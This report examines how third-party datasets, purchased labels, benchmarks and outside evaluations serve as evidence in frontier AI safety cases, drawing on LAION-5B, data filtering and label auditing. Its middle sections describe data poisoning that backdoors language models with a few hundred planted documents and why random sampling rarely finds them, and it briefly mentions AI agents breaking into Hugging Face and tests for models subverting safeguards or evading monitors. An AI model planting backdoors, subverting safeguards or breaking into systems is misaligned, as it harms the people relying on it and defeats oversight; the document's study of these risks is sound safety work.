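# Using third-party training data and external evaluation results as evidence in safety cases for frontier AI models

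## What a safety case is and where outside evidence enters it

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular system is safe enough to use under stated conditions. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and self-driving cars. Since about 2024, companies that build frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best in use, have started to adopt the method. Much of the evidence they can offer comes from outside the company: datasets they bought, judgements by experts they hired through a vendor, benchmarks (published sets of test questions) and reports by independent testers. Readers of the case have to decide how much this evidence proves, and the developer has to know what to redo when a piece of it turns out to be bad.

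Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance had traditionally meant following design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the move away from this approach to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that following rules gave a company little reason to think through the safety of its own system. A safety case makes the developer responsible for that thinking. The reader presumes that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise. Typically, the developer writes the safety case before a major decision such as a release, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. It is hard to establish whether safety cases make systems safer, and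 Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence. They also report that critics say safety cases breed false confidence, while most practitioners think they work.

### The parts of a case

A *claim* is a statement in the case that needs support. *Evidence* is whatever supports it, such as test results and records. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, and the *context* specifies the conditions under which that reasoning holds: which model, who can use it, behind which protections, and for how long. A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the reasoning that connects them. It has to be something a person can check, such as "The testers had an older version of the model"; "Testing is never perfect" is too vague to qualify.

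Buhl and colleagues call the top claim the "objective" and the context the "scope", and they sketch what the parts of a safety case might look like for a current model. Their objective is that the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. Their scope allows for a year of improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, plus some further training. Once the model goes beyond those allowances, the developer has to write a new case.

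People who write safety cases tend to say too little about the argument linking evidence to claims. Feakins and his co-authors point to a published template for cyber risk in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. Readers would have found the assumptions in that missing reasoning, and evidence from outside the developer comes with a lot of assumptions.

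Two sorts of claim matter most for present models. An *inability claim* is a claim that a model cannot do, or help a person do, a specified harmful thing. A *safeguard claim* is a claim that protections such as filters keep a capable model from causing a specified harm. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a threshold for switching from the first to the second. If a model can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers cannot easily get it to do so. An inability claim is enough until a model reaches that threshold, but then it becomes false and the developer needs a safeguard claim, supported by different evidence. For still more capable systems, Buhl and colleagues mention the possibility of arguing that the model would not use the dangerous abilities it has.

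### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to sell access to a model and writes in its safety case that the model gives a novice no meaningful help with a biological weapon. The developer means this as an inability claim, which says that the model would be no use for this purpose even with every filter off. Four pieces of outside evidence, meaning evidence the developer didn't produce, support the claim.

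- A supplier of scientific text states in writing that it removed all documents about enhancing dangerous pathogens before delivery.
- A vendor's biologists read 2,000 of the model's answers to weapons-related questions and attached a label to each, "helps a novice" or "does not help". All 2,000 got "does not help".
- The model scores well below human specialists on a laboratory-biology benchmark that a university group published.
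- An assessor, here an outside organisation that tests models, worked with the model for three weeks and reported that it found no meaningful help.

All of these items could be true and the claim could still be false, because each item supports the claim only with the help of an unstated premise.

To rely on the supplier's statement, the developer must assume that information missing from this corpus is also missing from the model. For this to be true, the supplier's filter must have caught the translations and lecture notes as well as the papers, and the developer's other sources of text must be free of the same material. The model must also be unable to work out the missing part from ordinary microbiology, or to look it up if the developer later gives it a search tool.

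Relying on the labels assumes that a biologist's opinion of an answer matches what the answer would do for a beginner. A specialist may judge a sentence harmless because it is textbook knowledge, even though it is the one the beginner was missing. Even if every label is right and the questions are a fair sample of what novices would ask, zero helpful answers in 2,000 rules out only rates above about 3 in 2,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. That is far too weak to show that a system meets an objective like Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million per year. Only an argument about what else would have to go wrong before harm occurred can support a claim that strong.

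To rely on the benchmark, the reader has to accept that a model that does badly on these questions would also do badly at helping a novice, and that the test measured the model's full ability. Errors in the answer key make the model look less capable, which makes the inability claim look stronger. If one keyed answer in ten is wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only about 90 per cent.

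The assessor found nothing and concludes in its report that there is nothing to find. That conclusion is justified only if the assessor searched about as hard as a determined misuser would, with the filters off, on the model that customers will get. Three weeks may or may not be enough for such a search, and readers can judge only if the report lists what the assessor tried.

### Four questions about any outside item

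The evidence has to be authentic, meaning that it comes from the people it is supposed to come from and nobody altered it on the way. This is a matter of provenance, the record of where data came from, who handled it and what they changed. For the labels, the developer would want to know that the promised biologists did the reading themselves rather than handing it to students or a language model.

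Outside evidence can be authentic but inaccurate. Labels can be wrong, and a supplier can sincerely misdescribe what its filter removed. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) borrows a distinction from the social sciences between reliability, which is the consistency of a measurement, and validity, which is the extent to which it reflects what it is supposed to measure. Reliability is only part of accuracy, because a benchmark with a wrong answer key will give the same wrong score every time.

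*Does the evidence bear on this claim and this version of the model?* Whether it bears on the claim is a question of validity. A score can accurately measure textbook recall and still have little to do with whether the model can help a novice with lab work. The version matters just as much, because developers keep training their models. If the assessor tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) from April and the developer releases the June model, the report supports a claim about the June model only when combined with an argument that nothing relevant changed in between.

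Pieces of evidence support a claim less strongly when they share a source of error than when they are independent. Suppose a safety case relies on four items, each with a 10 per cent chance of being misleading (the numbers here are invented). If those chances are independent, all four mislead together one time in 10,000. Now suppose that the supplier's filter, the vendor's questions, the benchmark and the assessor's test plan all started from the same published list of dangerous topics, and that there is a 5 per cent chance that the list omits the topic that matters. All four then fail together at least 5 per cent of the time, which is at least 500 times as often. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault spoils several pieces of evidence that people had thought independent. Inspecting the items one at a time cannot reveal it.

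It helps to keep these questions separate because each problem has a different fix. If the developer doubts that an item is authentic, it can check the vendor's records. To test accuracy, it can have a second group of experts relabel a sample. If the item doesn't bear on the claim, rechecking it won't help, and the developer needs another test.

### The two roles of training data

Three of the example's items are about the finished model, but the supplier's statement is about the data used to train it. Training data has two roles in a safety case. It shapes the model, and statements about it serve as evidence, which affects only what a reader is justified in believing.

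If the supplier writes again a month later to admit that its filter had a bug, the developer loses a piece of evidence, but the model itself does not change. The developer may be able to replace that evidence by testing the model directly for the knowledge in question. The problem is harder to fix if the developer also used the vendor's labels to train the model on which requests to refuse, and then learns that some of the labellers were guessing. Correcting the paperwork does not fix the model, because the guesses have already affected it. The developer has to retrain it or show that the damage is too small to matter.

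In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues put training data under scope, as part of the system description, and a report by external red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) under evidence. That works as long as the argument doesn't depend on what the data contained. The argument in the novice example does, so the training data has to appear under both scope and evidence.

### How far developers have got

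By 2025, most developers had published frontier safety policies rather than safety cases. A frontier safety policy is a company's plan for how it will evaluate its models for severe risks and what it will do about them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one. A policy covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system but has to show more. Buhl and colleagues point out that it must also justify the policy, by explaining why a model below the policy's thresholds is safe enough. According to Feakins and co-authors, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their policies, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research topic in 2024. Its researchers have since written sketches and templates, including the cyber one with the missing argument.

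OpenAI took up the idea publicly on 28 September 2026, two months after its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". The company doubted that anyone could soon make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

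*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language summary by 卜, describes how OpenAI reviews a safety case for a training run. Once the case exists, another member of the team looks for holes in it and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the people running the training have to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if a new problem, such as a newly found security hole, might invalidate the case. The dissent report is in effect an organised search for defeaters, and the pause plan lets OpenAI act on any that emerge later.

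Under the guidelines, as reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should also be able to trace every downstream use of a misaligned model (one that behaves in ways its makers did not intend), such as generating training data or grading another model's work, so that they can undo the effects. A developer that can do this for its own models' output has most of the tools it would need to trace and undo the effects of a bad batch of labels from a vendor.

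OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists safety cases among processes the company has already introduced, and says that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to customers. Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work it describes as "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims concern what a model is disposed to do, so they are not inability claims, and not quite safeguard claims. Each is specific enough for an outsider's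 finding to refute it, as a claim in a safety case should be.

Outside opinion is mixed. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the same blogger, thezvi, thought that fully adopting the September list would put OpenAI far ahead of present practice but still fall short of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Tom's Hardware reported in *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* that David Robinson, until recently OpenAI's Safety Transparency Lead, argued that the labs work with "far less redundancy and rigor" than nuclear engineering or aviation.

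### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and his co-authors make a more technical complaint, about the research literature as much as the companies. In established practice, they say, a safety case is a through-life document, which engineers begin with the design and revise until they take the system out of service. The frontier AI literature has mostly turned it into a justification that a developer writes after building the model, saying that tests found nothing bad. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Tests such as firing birds at the engines are one step among many.

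They also point out that advocates recommend safety cases for AI because the method has served dangerous industries. If AI developers keep the name but drop the techniques, that record is no longer a reason to use safety cases. The result risks becoming "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision already made.

Buhl and colleagues, whom Feakins and his co-authors criticise, said that they had chosen deployment as their main example. They also noted that people in some fields start the safety case before development and keep updating it. Feakins and his co-authors acknowledge this discussion, and later work by Hilton and colleagues that mentions steps during development, but complain that both are thin, so the disagreement is more about emphasis than principle. OpenAI's September guidelines partly meet the objection in practice, since they require the document before training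 starts or continues, but only for reinforcement learning, which comes late in the making of a model.

Another possible reply, which Feakins et al. reject, is that AI is too new for the old methods. They are right that novelty is no excuse for failing to record design decisions. But the aircraft comparison makes a through-life record look a little more useful for AI than it is. An engineer can usually explain why a thicker blade survives a bird strike. A developer who removes a class of documents from the training text can reasonably hope that the model will be less able to help with a weapon, but has to test the model to find out. A through-life record would therefore add to testing but could not replace much of it.

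Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and co-authors reply that a proper safety case consists of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

Their view changes how one should read the supplier's statement in the novice example. They give changes to training that limit a model's weapons-related capabilities as an example of a through-life measure. A developer that followed them would have written down, before buying the text, why it wanted those documents removed, how it would check the supplier's filter, and what it would do if the check failed. A developer that asks for the statement a week before release can no longer make those choices easily, because the model has already been trained on whatever was in the corpus.

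## Outside training datasets: the LAION-5B withdrawal and filtered training text

The supplier's statement in the novice example describes a body of text but supports a claim about a model. The assumptions that connect the statement to the claim have now had some testing, partly by accident.

### The LAION-5B withdrawal

LAION-5B is a list of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. LAION, a non-profit organisation, compiled it from Common Crawl, a free index of the web, and developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Anyone who trains on LAION-5B first downloads the images from their original addresses, so two developers who use it a year apart may end up with different images.

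LAION said it had filtered the list for illegal content before release. In September 2023 David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, began checking it for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He published his findings that December in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). He also described the work in an interview with Justin Hendrix, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). Researchers cannot lawfully search for such images, so his team viewed none. They started with the entries that LAION's own classifier had rated most likely to be sexually explicit, and submitted those addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view them, confirmed or rejected the matches.

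The team then searched the dataset for images similar in content to the confirmed ones, which produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to scan. A classifier from the child-safety group Thorn picked out suspected images that no database yet held, and the Canadian centre checked the top-scoring ones. Finally, the team compared hashes stored with the dataset against a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and changing anything in the file changes the hash.

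404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reported that the search found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside bodies validated 1,008. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the team had examined about 32 million entries, roughly half a per cent of the list, and called its count "a significant undercount". About 30 per cent of the links the team tried were already dead. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number might be two to five times what they had found.

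LAION took the dataset down on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published, and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. Cleaning the public copies was awkward because they sat in systems that log every change, so deleting only the few thousand links to abuse images would have left a log listing those links. When LAION (2024) reissued the list as Re-LAION-5B on 30 August 2024, it avoided this by also removing tens of millions of other entries. Anyone with an old copy can delete the entries missing from the new list without learning which links were illegal.

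LAION found those links by matching its records against 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, plus a list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, leaving about 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions. That figure is an upper bound only on links to material those organisations already knew about, though LAION calls it a "strict upper bound" and says it refutes claims of many thousands. The lists don't include abuse images that nobody had reported, and exact hash matching misses known images that someone has resized.

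LAION also argues that the problem was smaller because about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were probably dead by December 2023. That is a fair point about someone downloading the images in 2024, but it doesn't apply to a model trained in 2022, because a link that was dead by 2023 may well have worked when the developer downloaded the image. Nobody can now tell from the list exactly which images Stable Diffusion was trained on.

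### The models stayed as they were

Withdrawing the list did not change the models developers had already trained on it. Thiel told Hendrix that "the majority of the harm is really in the models", and guessed that thousands of models were derived from one version, Stable Diffusion 1.5. He wanted people to stop distributing any that lacked added safety measures, but at the end of December 2023 he knew of no model that had been removed.

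Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for another eight months. Its publisher, Runway ML, took it down on 29 August 2024, the day before the cleaned list appeared and a few days after a Berkeley researcher asked why it was still there. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway describing the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained research models. The removal had limited effect, because Comfy-Org offers an archival copy on its Hugging Face page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, and describes it as hash-identical to Runway's file.

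The effect of the illegal images on the models is less clear. The Stanford report, in a passage quoted by 404 Media, says that their presence does not necessarily have a drastic influence on the output, because a model can produce such images by combining what it has learned separately about children and about sexual activity. The report adds that the images probably do have some influence, and that repeated copies reinforce the likeness of particular victims.

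The same reasoning limits what a clean dataset can prove. Suppose a developer trains a model on the standard version of Re-LAION-5B and claims that the model therefore cannot generate abuse images. That version still contains pictures of children and most of the original's adult pornography, so the model can combine the two. A stricter version also removes most of the pornography, which is much more relevant to the claim. Someone has to test the model to learn what it can generate. The dataset scan is good evidence for a different, narrower claim, that the developer does not hold images the child-protection bodies had listed by July 2024.

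A smaller case shows how trained models can remain after their training data is taken down. The NudeNet dataset of more than 700,000 images, which researchers used to build nudity detectors, had been available for download since 2019. A scan described in the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* found nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images or other harmful images of minors. The centre had these images removed from the download site. Of 50 academic projects connected with NudeNet that it reviewed, 13 had used the dataset's images and 29 had used the classifier already trained on them, which the removal did not affect.

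### Filtered text and missing knowledge

Developers hope that removing text containing dangerous knowledge before training will prevent a model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, and varied the filtering.

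Their filter began with a list of keywords that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Any document with at least two of the keywords counted as suspect. The strong filter deleted all suspect documents, 8.42 per cent of the main corpus. The weak filter did the same to the main corpus, but for the final phase of training a small classifier checked the suspect documents and restored nearly half of them. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used for training.

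The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on it, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing, so the team removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model is never shown the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

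The team then tried to supply the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with conventional safeguards, which developers add after the main training and which others can typically undo within several hundred steps. This matters for an inability claim because a little further training tends to bring back knowledge that a model has only learned to withhold, so a model that still lacks the knowledge after thousands of steps probably never had it. O'Brien and colleagues make this connection to safety cases, though they also point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can run more at little extra expense. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good material, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000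 to make.

Filtering no longer protects when someone supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered questions about a paper well when its abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a second safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous topics, blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. A developer who relies on filtered text therefore has to state in the safety case's scope that the model has no search tool, or argue separately about what the tool can find. O'Brien and colleagues add that a user with such a tool could search without the model's help. That is true of simple look-ups, but it is less reassuring if the model can explain what it finds to a beginner.

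Filtering also seems to work for keeping facts out of a model but not for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than models that had seen it. They guess that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness needs no precise knowledge and can emerge from almost any text. If they are right, a supplier's filter offers little support for claims about what a model is disposed to do, such as the four that Apollo Research is to examine at OpenAI.

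A further weakness is that the keyword list, the benchmark and the text for the retraining attack all came from the WMDP project, so they are open to the same common-cause failure as the evidence in the novice example. This matters more for a safety case than for the experiment. The models were also small and weak by current standards, and the researchers could compare them with an otherwise identical unfiltered model. A frontier developer is unlikely to pay for a second full training run just for comparison, so it would have weaker evidence that the filter made the difference.

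Developers have said much less about their own filters. By mid-2025 several, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering harmful content from training text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none said precisely what they removed, how they removed it, how much of it there was, or how they checked that the filter had worked. A reader of a safety case needs those details before treating the filter as evidence.

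### Planted documents

The supplier in the novice example was honest, if perhaps mistaken, but someone could deliberately plant documents in a corpus to make the model misbehave, which researchers call data poisoning. Attackers often try to create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so that the model passes ordinary tests.

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to backdoor language models of every size they tested. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents among the training text. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared.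 One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked even in the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model.

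The same pattern held for fine-tuning, when developers train a model further on smaller, curated sets of examples, many of them bought from contractors. Here the backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack needed about as many planted examples among 100,000 clean ones as among 1,000.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later safety training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In a separate experiment, with a backdoor that switched the model's language, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. All the behaviours they tested were simple, and a more complex one might need more poisoned documents. Their largest model is also far smaller than a frontier model. Still, the number of poisoned documents needed stayed flat over a twentyfold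 range of model sizes, so a developer who argues that a corpus's size protects it has to explain why this pattern would not hold for larger models.

### What a sample can find

The usual way to check a large delivery is to read a random sample, which works well for common defects. If 2 per cent of a corpus is badly garbled, a sample of 10,000 documents will give an estimate accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points 19 times out of 20, whether the corpus holds a million documents or a billion.

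For planted documents the arithmetic is much worse. If someone has planted *k* documents and a reviewer reads a random fraction *f* of the corpus, the chance of meeting at least one of them is

$$1 - (1 - f)^k.$$

With *k* = 250, the reviewer has to read about 1.2 per cent of the corpus for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one planted document. The corpus for Souly and colleagues' largest model had 260 billion tokens. If its documents averaged 1,680 tokens, as the planted ones did, it had about 155 million documents, and the reviewer would have to read nearly 1.9 million of them. A sample of 10,000 would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of containing a planted document. If the corpus were ten times the size, the reviewer would have to read ten times as many documents, but the attacker would apparently not need to plant any more.

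Purchased fine-tuning data is easier to check because there is less of it. If 250 examples in a set of 100,000 are planted, a random sample of 1,200 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a few people can read that many in a week. They would still have to recognise the planted example, which a competent attacker would try to make look ordinary.

Software can check an entire dataset, as O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter did, but it needs criteria for what to look for. Abuse images are unusually easy to search for because public bodies maintain lists of known ones, whereas no such list exists for planted text. Thiel found the images in LAION-5B by looking where they were likely to be and matching against a list. Random sampling would have worked poorly for these images too, since a million random entries would have had only about a one-in-six chance of including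 any of the 1,008 validated images.

### Hashes, provenance records and re-scans

LAION's clean-up relied on image hashes it had computed for another purpose. In March 2023, after Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had shown how attackers might tamper with web datasets, LAION hashed the images behind its links so that developers could check each downloaded image against its hash and discard any that someone had swapped. A year later, LAION used the same hashes to search for known abuse images without opening the links.

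A matching hash shows that a file is the same one somebody hashed earlier. It doesn't show that the file was good at the time, since a document planted before the crawl is hashed along with everything else. LAION used MD5, an old method that lets an attacker prepare two different files with the same hash, so a developer worried about deliberate tampering would choose a newer method. Hashes work well for connecting evidence to a model. If a supplier hashes the files it scanned and the developer hashes the files it trained on, anyone with both lists can check that the scan covered the training data.

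Provenance records help narrow a search after something has gone wrong. In 2025, Amazon found hundreds of thousands of items of suspected abuse material in data it had gathered for training and removed them before training its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). It did not tell child-safety officials where the items came from. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes a statement in which the company said it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it would lack the information to make its reports actionable. Even if the filtering worked perfectly, a developer that cannot name the source of bad files cannot tell which other files came from the same place, and the police cannot follow up on them.

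An independent re-scan can establish that a corpus contains nothing on a given list as of a given date. Because these lists grow, a safety case that cites a re-scan should give the date of the list used. The scan can be repeated only if the developer has kept the files or suitable hashes. Text files are worth keeping for another reason, which is that reviewers cannot tell from a hash whether a document explains how to enhance a pathogen.

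### What developers disclose about their data

Outsiders can rarely run any of these checks on a frontier model, because developers seldom say what they trained on. Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because it was public. He told Hendrix he suspected other generative models had the same problem to varying degrees.

The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on what they publish, covers what Anthropic disclosed about the training data for its Claude 4 models. Anthropic named the kinds of data it used: public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by labelling services and paid contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and text it had generated itself. It also named its web crawler and explained how site owners can block it. It declined to name its main public datasets, licensors or data vendors, or to give the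 size of the corpus, saying this was proprietary. It added that naming licensed sources "does not necessarily make the development more responsible".

That may be right for the public, since most readers would learn little about safety from a list of company names. The answers on filtering are a bigger gap. Anthropic said that its cleaning methods included deduplication and classification, and Stanford CRFM gave it no credit because the description was too broad. The centre's example of a good answer includes the specific technique, such as matching hashes against NCMEC's database. A developer could publish that detail without naming any supplier.

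Hashes would also let a developer keep its sources private while remaining accountable for them. The developer could publish one hash of its complete inventory of training files before release. The hash would not reveal the inventory's contents, but an assessor with confidential access could later use it to confirm that the inventory had not been changed, for example after a supplier failed.

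## Checking purchased labels and training environments

Hashing a file of purchased labels doesn't show who made the judgements or whether they were good. Developers buy labels by the thousand through staffing companies, and in September 2026 news outlets reported that some of the labellers had been asking chatbots for the answers.

### The dismissed contractors

Hundreds of OpenAI contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* for 404 Media. For each conversation, a contractor summarises what the user wanted, then criticises several versions of the reply and rates them from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop talking as if it were a person. The contractors flag only obvious factual mistakes, and safety checks happen elsewhere, according to Tom's Hardware's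 *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. Labels like these could therefore support a claim about whether a model flatters people, but they would hardly support a claim about whether it could help someone build a weapon.

Eight days later, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. He drew on anonymous interviews with three of the workers and on internal documents, one of which put some projects at more than ten thousand contractors. Two of the three workers said employers had dismissed people for using AI. One admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of their work. Another said "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Two had worked for Mercor,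 a company that hires experts to help train AI models. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to the extract in Slashdot's post of the same title (2026).

Mercor's statement makes it easy to believe that dismissals happen, but the number is unknown because the closest available figure is "tons".

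Some contractors review the work of others, mostly by eye, looking for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots, and tasks finished suspiciously fast. Their instructions forbid automated AI detectors as unreliable. Reviewers also may not use AI themselves, even Grammarly, or tell a suspected contractor what raised their suspicion. When unsure, they post the example in a Slack channel and ask colleagues.

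This method can catch someone who pastes in a chatbot's written critique, but a numerical rating contains no punctuation that would reveal its source. A contractor who copies the chatbot's rating, adds two clumsy sentences and waits a few minutes will probably pass. The method also can't identify people who do bad work without a chatbot. A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or picking the worst on purpose. "It does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse," they said, according to the fuller quotation in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

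Mercor's policy deals with the worker. A buyer also needs to know what happened to the labels that worker had already delivered, because it may have trained a model on them before anyone noticed the problem.

### How many labellers use AI

The best-known measurement of how many crowd workers use language models dates from 2023. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, paid 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. As *Generated Data Fouls Human Datasets* explains, the researchers trained a classifier to tell human summaries from ones ChatGPT had written, and recorded the workers' keystrokes. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports the group's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of workers used language models to produce text. Later work found that disabling copy and paste, showing the task as an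 image or asking people not to use AI could reduce the practice but not end it.

Applying that figure to people rating ChatGPT replies would be a mistake. Writing a summary is tedious and a chatbot does it in seconds, while raters may pick the better of two answers faster without one. But chatbots have improved a lot since 2023, and many AI trainers now have to write at length, and both changes could make chatbot use more common.

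Newer evidence is more reassuring but comes from an interested party. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online surveys, which found little sign of chatbots in its survey data. The participants had high approval ratings from earlier work, and they were answering surveys rather than labelling anything. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could get into such surveys, declined to collaborate. He pointed out that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and that outsiders cannot test its authenticity checker.

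The evidence that AI trainers use AI to do their work is mainly anecdotal. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* relays New Scientist interviews with trainers under false names. "Alice" said the practice was widespread and that only the careless get caught, since anyone can tell a chatbot to avoid its usual habits. "Bob" used AI against the rules and was then promoted to a job catching others who did, with the help of software that took screenshots at random moments. "Carol" began by checking her work with a language model, and now uses one model to help write test scenarios and another to produce the accompanying files.

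A buyer has to measure the quality of its own batch, because none of this provides a rate to use in a safety case.

### Auditing a batch of labels

An audit starts with written instructions, prepared before the vendor does any work. The developer defines "harmful", gives examples of difficult cases (a chemistry question from a student, a poisoning in a crime novel), and numbers each version of the document. Each label includes the number of the version the labeler used. Tom's Hardware reported that a Project Lily reviewer complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. Two careful people working from different versions can disagree, and without the version numbers an auditor could mistake their disagreement for carelessness.

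Next, the developer mixes in prompts whose correct labels its own experts have already settled. Most of these prompts have to be harmful. If only 2 per cent of a batch is harmful, a labeller who marks everything "harmless" without reading it will be right 98 per cent of the time. The developer also needs more than a handful, because someone who misses one harmful prompt in five has a 33 per cent chance of getting five right, but only about a 1 per cent chance of getting twenty right. The experts' labels must themselves be correct, which isn't guaranteed even in published benchmarks. And because experts find it easier to write blatant examples than disguised ones, a labeller can pass the whole set and still miss the disguised prompts that matter.

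The developer also has two people label some of the same prompts without seeing each other's answers. The percentage of prompts they agree on is nearly useless when one answer is rare. Suppose they label the same 1,000 prompts and each marks 20 as harmful, but only 10 of those are the same. They agree on those 10 and on the 970 that neither marked, which is 98 per cent of the prompts, even though each labels as harmless half of the prompts the other labels as harmful.

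Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two people who used each label equally often but at random, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two people who each mark a random 2 per cent of prompts as harmful will both say "harmful" 0.04 per cent of the time (0.02 × 0.02) and both say "harmless" 96.04 per cent of the time (0.98 × 0.98). So $p_e$ is 0.9608. With 970 plus 10 agreements in 1,000, $p_o$ is 0.98, and

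$$\kappa = \frac{0.98 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} \approx 0.49.$$

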